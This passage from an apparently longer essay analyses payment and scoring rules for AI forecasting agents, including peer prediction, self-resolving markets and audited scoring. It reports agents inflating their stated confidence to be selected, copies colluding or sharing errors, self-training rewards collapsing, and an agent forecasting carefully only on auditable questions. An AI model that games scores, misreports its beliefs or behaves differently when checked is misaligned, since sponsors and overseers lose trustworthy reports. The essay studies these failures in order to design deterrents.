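The fixed sum mostly rewards agents for making a deposit. An agent with no evidence earns nearly as much as one with good evidence, and would find the pool worth entering if the sum were more than about $4. Betting the sponsor's money is far cheaper and deters the agent that reports 0.5, but it also creates disagreement from which an averager can profit. The repaired rule is therefore the only subsidy here that leaves nothing for either kind of uninformed agent. *A Market for Trading Forecasts* (2022) proposes a related arrangement, in which a client's subsidy depends on how much the market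 improves on the client's own forecast.

Hanson's automated market also pays for improvement, but measures it against the latest price. In the Brier version, an uninformed agent who moves the price from b to r expects to lose (r − b)². Opening more accounts doesn't help, because an operator's total payment depends only on the first and last prices in its series of trades. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) uses the same kind of payment when nobody will observe the outcome.

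An outsider can still profit from averaging in such a market, but the profit is no longer guaranteed. Suppose one trader moves the price from 0.5 to 0.2 and the outsider moves it back to 0.5, then another trader moves it to 0.8 and the outsider again moves it back to 0.5. The outsider makes 18 cents whatever happens. But when the first trade arrives, the outsider can't know that someone will soon make the opposite one. If the first trader was right, moving the price back loses money on average.

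### Fees and direct payment

If a platform also wants to reward volume, it can use the earlier break-even condition for wash trades as a safe limit. The combined fees on both sides of a trade, after rebates, should at least equal the combined rewards. An operator that trades with itself then can't profit, even if nobody intercepts its orders.

For a trader who would have traded anyway, a volume reward within this limit is a discount on fees, so the platform could charge less instead. The reward can still be useful if it moves money between groups, for example from takers to the makers who post orders.

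Fees also keep out some informed traders. At Polymarket's 0.05 rate for elections, a taker pays a fee of 1.25 cents on a share priced at 50 cents. An agent that believes the probability is 0.51 would expect to lose money by buying, so the price stays slightly wrong.

Instead of running a market, a sponsor can pay a few agents with good forecasting records. This avoids subsidizing a crowd and lets the sponsor ask for reasoning as well as a number. As with tournament records, the sponsor should count only forecasts made after the operator has named the account. A flat fee is risky because the operator can switch to a cheaper model once the sponsor has hired the agent, so part of the pay should still depend on how much the agent's forecasts improve on the public estimate.

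The sponsor should also avoid choosing agents by their stated confidence. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, ran groups of six language-model agents in which a coordinator selected the two most confident. When the agents' payoff depended only on selection, they raised their stated confidence by 22 percentage points on average. Adding a Brier score to the payoff reduced the increase to 7 points, but about half of the agents that could gain a place by exaggerating still did so.

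A small exaggeration costs an agent very little. If the score is worth $10 × (1 − squared error), overstating a probability by d costs 10d² dollars on average. An agent that gains 40 cents from being chosen can therefore profitably overstate by up to 20 percentage points if that gets it chosen.

### Good forecasters with little money

The rules that deter uninformed agents require a stake, and an agent's earnings grow with its stake. Suppose a sponsor bets $50 on 0.5 in a wagering pool, and a single agent can spend 50 cents on research that moves its belief to 0.7 or 0.3. To recover the 50 cents, it has to wager $16.67. If that money is locked up for a year and could have earned 5 percent elsewhere, the agent gives up another 83 cents, more than it spent on the research. Poorer agents therefore find it especially hard to profit from long-range questions.

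The sponsor can't solve this by letting agents walk away from their losses. Under the $20 contract described above, an agent that reports 1 on an even-odds event gains $5 if the event happens and loses $15 if it doesn't. If the agent can lose only its $1 deposit, it gains $2 on average without knowing anything, and it can turn this into a steady income by using a thousand accounts.

A safer approach is to let an agent move the estimate only as far as its deposit covers, as happens in Hanson's market when a trader runs out of money. With $1 at stake, the agent could report at most 0.548. An agent that believed 0.7 would then expect to earn 34 cents before the entry fee, compared with 80 cents if it could report 0.7. The contract would be safe from uninformed agents, but it would no longer pay for research that costs 50 cents.

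The sponsor or an outside investor could provide the missing stake in return for a share of the profit. But whoever provides it takes on the risk that the agent knows nothing, and so faces the same screening problem. Backers would probably want a track record first, which an agent can build cheaply by making many small bets on questions that resolve within days.

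## Paying agents when few outcomes can be checked

Most of the payment rules described so far need someone to find out what happened. A forecast about 2050 resolves too late for that. Nobody can observe whether a subsidy raised employment, because that would require seeing the same economy without the subsidy. Other outcomes are observable but expensive to check. In these cases, a sponsor can pay agents by comparing their reports with each other, or check a few reports at random and attach large payments to those.

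### Paying for agreement

Suppose a sponsor asks two agents whether the subsidy raised employment. Both start with a 10 percent belief that it did. Each agent's research gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. An agent whose research gives a yes should still expect a 62 percent chance that the other will say no. If the sponsor pays the agents for matching answers, this agent will say no too.

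Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, solves this problem. The sponsor converts each agent's answer into a probability that the other agent will say yes, here 0.385 after a yes and 0.216 after a no. It then scores that probability against the other agent's answer. If each agent is paid $10 × (1 − squared error), an agent whose research points to yes expects 28 cents more for reporting yes than no, as long as the other agent is honest. The sponsor never learns the truth, but it has to know the starting odds and how accurate the research is.

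The central weakness is that honesty isn't the only stable arrangement. If both agents always answer "no", each earns $9.53 and neither can gain by switching. If both do the research and report it honestly, each earns $8.13 on average, before paying for the research.

Scoring many questions together removes this profit. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) rewards language-model agents using a determinant-based score. For yes-or-no questions, the sponsor multiplies the fraction of questions on which both agents say yes by the fraction on which both say no, subtracts the product of the fractions for the two kinds of disagreement, and squares the result. Before squaring, the honest agents in the example get 0.10 × 0.58 − 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.032, while agents that always say no get 0. An agent that swaps yes and no on every question earns as much as an honest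 one, so the proof guarantees honesty only up to a relabelling of the answers.

Agents can still be paid for agreeing on something irrelevant. Suppose both say yes whenever a question has an even number of words, as half of them do. They always agree, and their figure before squaring is 0.25, so they earn about 60 times as much as the honest pair. People would have to arrange such a rule beforehand.

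### Why copies of one model make this worse

Copies of a model can give the same answer without colluding. They have the same training and often read the same search results, so wording that nudges one copy toward yes probably nudges the others too. Copies do sometimes disagree, but one copy's answer may mostly help predict what the model tends to say, and peer prediction pays for that whether or not the answer is true.

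Different models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent.

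A formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana's *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) gives the chance that two agents both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, that chance is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The table assumes that each agent accepts 10 percent of false claims. The two middle correlations are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured by probing the activations of 15 open models.

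| Pair of agents | Correlation of errors | Both accept a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 1.0% |
| Different model families | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| Same family | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| Copies that always err together | 1 | 10.0% |

Choosing models from different families helped even less in practice. With one kind of probe, pairs from different families both accepted 8.9 percent of false claims, compared with 9.8 percent for pairs from the same family. With another kind, the mixed pairs did slightly worse. Gorbett and colleagues also cite a study by Kohli in which a panel of nine leading models provided only about as much independent information as two independent votes.

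A sponsor can detect some shared errors without knowing any answers by asking about a claim and its opposite separately. If two agents accept both, they share an error, because one of the two must be false. But if both agents accept the false claim and reject the true one, the sponsor can't distinguish their shared error from agreement on the truth.

### Agreement as a training reward

Developers have tested training a model by rewarding agreement among its own answers. The trainer samples several answers to a question, treats the most common one as correct, and rewards every sample that matches it. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), the reward jumped just as accuracy collapsed during long training, and the model ended up writing essentially random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question.

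This does not always happen. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that rewards computed from a model's own outputs could improve Qwen models in mathematics and science, which their earlier training had covered well. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) found that wrong majority answers became correct about three times as often as they would from resampling alone. The paper's explanation is that one wrong label barely affects the answer to its own question, and that errors specific to single questions cancel out over a large batch. Errors that many questions share, such as a popular misconception, do not cancel out, so majority reward is least reliable for the errors a sponsor most needs to catch.

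Paying for surprising agreement is safer than paying for agreement alone. Under the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Prelec published in 2004, each respondent gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. An answer earns the logarithm of the ratio between its actual share and the share that respondents typically predicted. A second term rewards accurate predictions. Suppose six of eight sampled answers are "true", and all eight came with a prediction that 60 percent would be. Each "true" answer earns ln(0.75/0.60) = 0.22, and each "false" answer earns ln(0.25/0.40) = −0.47.

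When the two terms have equal weight, the scores in a group always add up to zero. If every sample in a group gives the same answer and prediction, each one therefore scores zero. GRPO, the training method described earlier, compares each sample with its group's average, so the model learns nothing from such a group either.

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used this score to train a model not to give in to users who push a view. On true-or-false questions, the share of answers that flipped under pressure fell from 23 to 4 percent, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80 to 93 percent. They also prove that giving in earns less on average than honesty in a very large group, assuming each sample acts as a rational player with private evidence. The score elicits the model's own belief, so it can't correct a false belief the model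 sincerely holds.

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) use a separate model, called the expert, to score agents' answers. The expert estimates the probability of one agent's answer, then estimates it again after reading a second agent's answer. The second agent earns the increase in log probability. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy, and then retrained it with these scores. Retraining restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters and did not have the right answers.

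The proof shows that honesty is the best-paid equilibrium when agents and experts start from the same beliefs, but it does not rule out collusion. In one test with four copies of Llama-3.1-8B and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers outscored honest ones when two or more copies were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, honest answers still scored higher when two copies were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. The method also worked unevenly across subjects. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, which is discouraging for forecasts that depend on knowing facts.

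### A market that settles itself

Srinivasan and colleagues replace the outcome with a better-informed agent. Agents report one at a time, and each sees all the earlier reports. After every report the market stops with a fixed probability α. The last k agents receive a flat fee, and everyone before them is scored against the final report. If an agent moves the estimate from q′ to q and the final report is r, its payment is

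b × [r ln(q/q′) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q′))],

where b sets the scale. This is Hanson's logarithmic payment averaged over the final report instead of settled by the outcome.

For example, suppose b is $100, k is 2 and the market starts at 0.5. Each agent has one piece of evidence, which doubles or halves the odds. The market happens to stop after the fifth report, at 0.89.

| Agent | Evidence | Report | Payment |
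|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | For | 0.67 | +$21.07 |
| 2 | For | 0.80 | +$10.53 |
| 3 | Against | 0.67 | −$10.53 |
| 4 | For | 0.80 | Flat fee |
| 5 | For | 0.89 | Flat fee |

Agent 3 reported honestly but was unlucky. When it reported, it expected the final report to average 0.67, which would have earned it $4.87. If it had falsely claimed to have favorable evidence and reported 0.89, it would have expected to earn only $1.28, even with just two agents left to report.

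The gap of k agents limits an agent's influence over the report that determines its pay. Suppose the first agent's evidence can lead only to a forecast of 0.49 or 0.99, and the next agent knows almost nothing. If the first agent believes 0.49 but reports 0.99, the next agent will trust it and also report about 0.99. If the first agent is scored against the next agent's report, it earns about $64 by lying and about 2 cents by telling the truth. With enough informed agents in between, the false report has little effect on the final one.

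Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by lying if it expects the others to be honest. The proof assumes that:

- agents are rational and care only about average pay;
- they share the same starting beliefs, and all know this;
- different evidence always leads an agent to a different probability;
- agents' evidence is independent once the true answer is fixed;
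- every agent knows at least a minimum amount, and no evidence is close to conclusive.

Copies of a model can easily violate the fourth condition. Suppose five copies read the same article and each treats the earlier reports as separate evidence. The article supports a probability of 0.67, but the estimate climbs to 0.97. The first three copies collect $51 between them, mostly for counting one article several times.

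An uninformed final agent does little harm if it repeats the previous report. In the table, the final report would then be 0.80 and agent 1 would still earn $14.91. But the flat fee gives the final agent no reason to do this. If it reported 0.10 instead, agent 1 would lose $33.62 and agent 3, whose evidence was misleading, would gain $44.15.

The fee can also attract reward farmers. If the sponsor wants about 20 scored reports and sets k at 5, the market stops after each report with probability 1/25. An account that repeats the current estimate earns nothing if the sponsor scores its report, but it has an 18 percent chance of being among the last five, which earn the fee. With a $5 fee, it makes 92 cents on average. The sponsor can limit this by keeping the fee small, since the fee doesn't change what a risk-neutral agent should report.

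Collusion is a more serious problem, because an operator could move the estimate from 0.5 to 0.99 with one account and fill the rest of the queue with accounts that repeat 0.99. The first account would earn $63.71 without any evidence. Random stopping means the operator can't be sure of supplying the final report, but this protection weakens as the operator's share of the accounts grows. Even without collusion, if every copy of a model defaults to 0.9, the first copy earns $36.81 and the others earn nothing.

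Srinivasan and colleagues suggest averaging several final reports, which reduces the damage from one careless agent, or ending the market with k trusted agents. Trusted agents also help against collusion if they have their own evidence. The sponsor should also score every agent against the same final report. If each agent is instead paid sooner, based on the report a fixed number of steps later, agents that alternate between 0 and 1 can in principle collect unlimited payments. Srinivasan and colleagues leave empirical tests of the market to future work.

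### Audited Pivot Scoring

A platform that checks a few outcomes doesn't have to rely on agreement. Zhou and colleagues designed Audited Pivot Scoring for agents that compete for limited places. Each agent submits a contribution, such as a set of documents, and reports the probability that the contribution is relevant. The platform uses the contributions with the highest reported probabilities. Their tests, described earlier, showed that a Brier score reduces exaggeration but doesn't stop it.

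The rule pays an agent that reports r

−G − C + (z/ε) × [vy + η(1 − (r − y)²)].

G is the value to the agent of being chosen. The compensation term subtracts G to remove the incentive to exaggerate. The platform audits each contribution with probability ε, whether or not it chose that contribution, and z is 1 if the contribution is audited and 0 otherwise. Dividing by ε keeps the average payment the same however rare audits are. y is 1 if the audit finds the contribution relevant, v is the value of the agent's place, and η sets the weight of the Brier score.

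The pivot charge, C, is what the other agents lose, measured by their own reports, because this agent takes a place. With a single place worth 1, the winner's charge is the highest rival report. Suppose that report is 0.6 and an agent believes its contribution has a 0.5 chance of being relevant. If it reports 0.7, it wins a place worth 0.5 on average and pays 0.6 for it. With η = 1, it also loses 0.04 on the Brier score, so exaggerating costs it 0.14 in total.

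Zhou and colleagues prove that an agent does better by reporting honestly than by reporting anything else, whatever the others report. This holds if agents care only about their average pay in the current round, audits do not depend on the reports, and the platform knows exactly what a place is worth to each agent. The proof does not cover collusion or outside benefits such as a better reputation.

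The main test with language models used 200 web-search queries. Six agents, two each running Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, competed for two places. A tool showed each agent the expected payoff of every permitted report, but the agent chose which to submit.

| Payment rule | Average gap between report and belief | Agents below the cutoff that reported above it | Same places as honest reports |
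|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score only | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% |
| Brier score and compensation | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| Audited Pivot Scoring | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

Compensation accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and in theory the simpler rule in the second row encourages honesty just as well. The pivot charge mainly helps when agents miscalculate. In simulations with small errors in the estimated payoffs, who got which place changed in 11.2 percent of cases under the full rule and 18.6 percent under the simpler one.

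The table shows that models can usually find the best option in a list of payoffs, but not that they would report honestly without the list, because Zhou and colleagues tested models without it only when there was no compensation. Under the plain Brier score, the list may have increased exaggeration. About half of the eligible agents crossed the cutoff without it and three-quarters with it, probably because they could see from the list which exaggerations raised their payoff.

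The rule is also sensitive to the value of G. When the platform's estimate of G was off by 5 percent, computer-chosen reports produced the same places as honest ones in only 46.5 percent of cases under this rule and about 15 percent under the simpler one.

Agents can farm the score even when they report honestly. An agent that submits a worthless document and correctly reports 0 gets the maximum Brier score, so it earns η on average for contributing nothing. An entry fee of η would remove this profit without changing what any agent should report, but some useful agents that fail to win a place would lose money.

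### How often to audit, and how large a penalty

If an audit can prove misconduct outright, such as an invented source, the calculation is simple. A false report is unprofitable when

audit probability × penalty > gain.

If the false report gains 40 cents and the sponsor audits 5 percent of reports, the fine has to exceed $8.

A single outcome can't prove that a reported probability was false, since an event with a true probability of 0.5 will often happen even when an agent reports 0.7. The penalty therefore has to be an average loss under a scoring rule. Suppose an audited report earns K × ((0.5 − x)² − (r − x)²), where 0.5 is the public estimate, r is the report and x is the outcome. As before, the average cost of overstating a belief grows with the square of the overstatement. To cancel a gain of 40 cents from overstating by 20 percentage points, K times the audit probability has to be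 at least $10, because 0.2² × $10 = $0.40. The table assumes that each check costs $20.

| Audit probability | K needed | Largest loss on an audited report | Average cost of checking per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10 | $7.50 | $20 |
| 30% | $33 | $25 | $6 |
| 5% | $200 | $150 | $1 |

Rare audits save the sponsor money but require larger deposits from agents. With audits at 5 percent, an agent would need a deposit of up to $150 to face the full penalty. Payments also become erratic. When Zhou and colleagues cut the audit rate from 100 to 10 percent, the variance of payments rose about 15-fold in the web-search task and 30-fold in a task about diagnosing database faults.

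No affordable penalty stops every small exaggeration. If an agent can win the 40 cents by overstating by 5 points, the sponsor needs a K of $3,200 at the 5 percent audit rate to deter it. Removing the gain with the compensation term is cheaper.

Audits also have to cover the questions the sponsor cares about. If the sponsor can check only forecasts that resolve within a month, an agent can read the date in each question, forecast carefully when an audit is possible, and give an uninformative answer about 2050. The sponsor can also ask about earlier events that bear on the distant one, such as next year's construction starts for a forecast of housing in 2050, but honest answers about those events don't guarantee an honest forecast for 2050.
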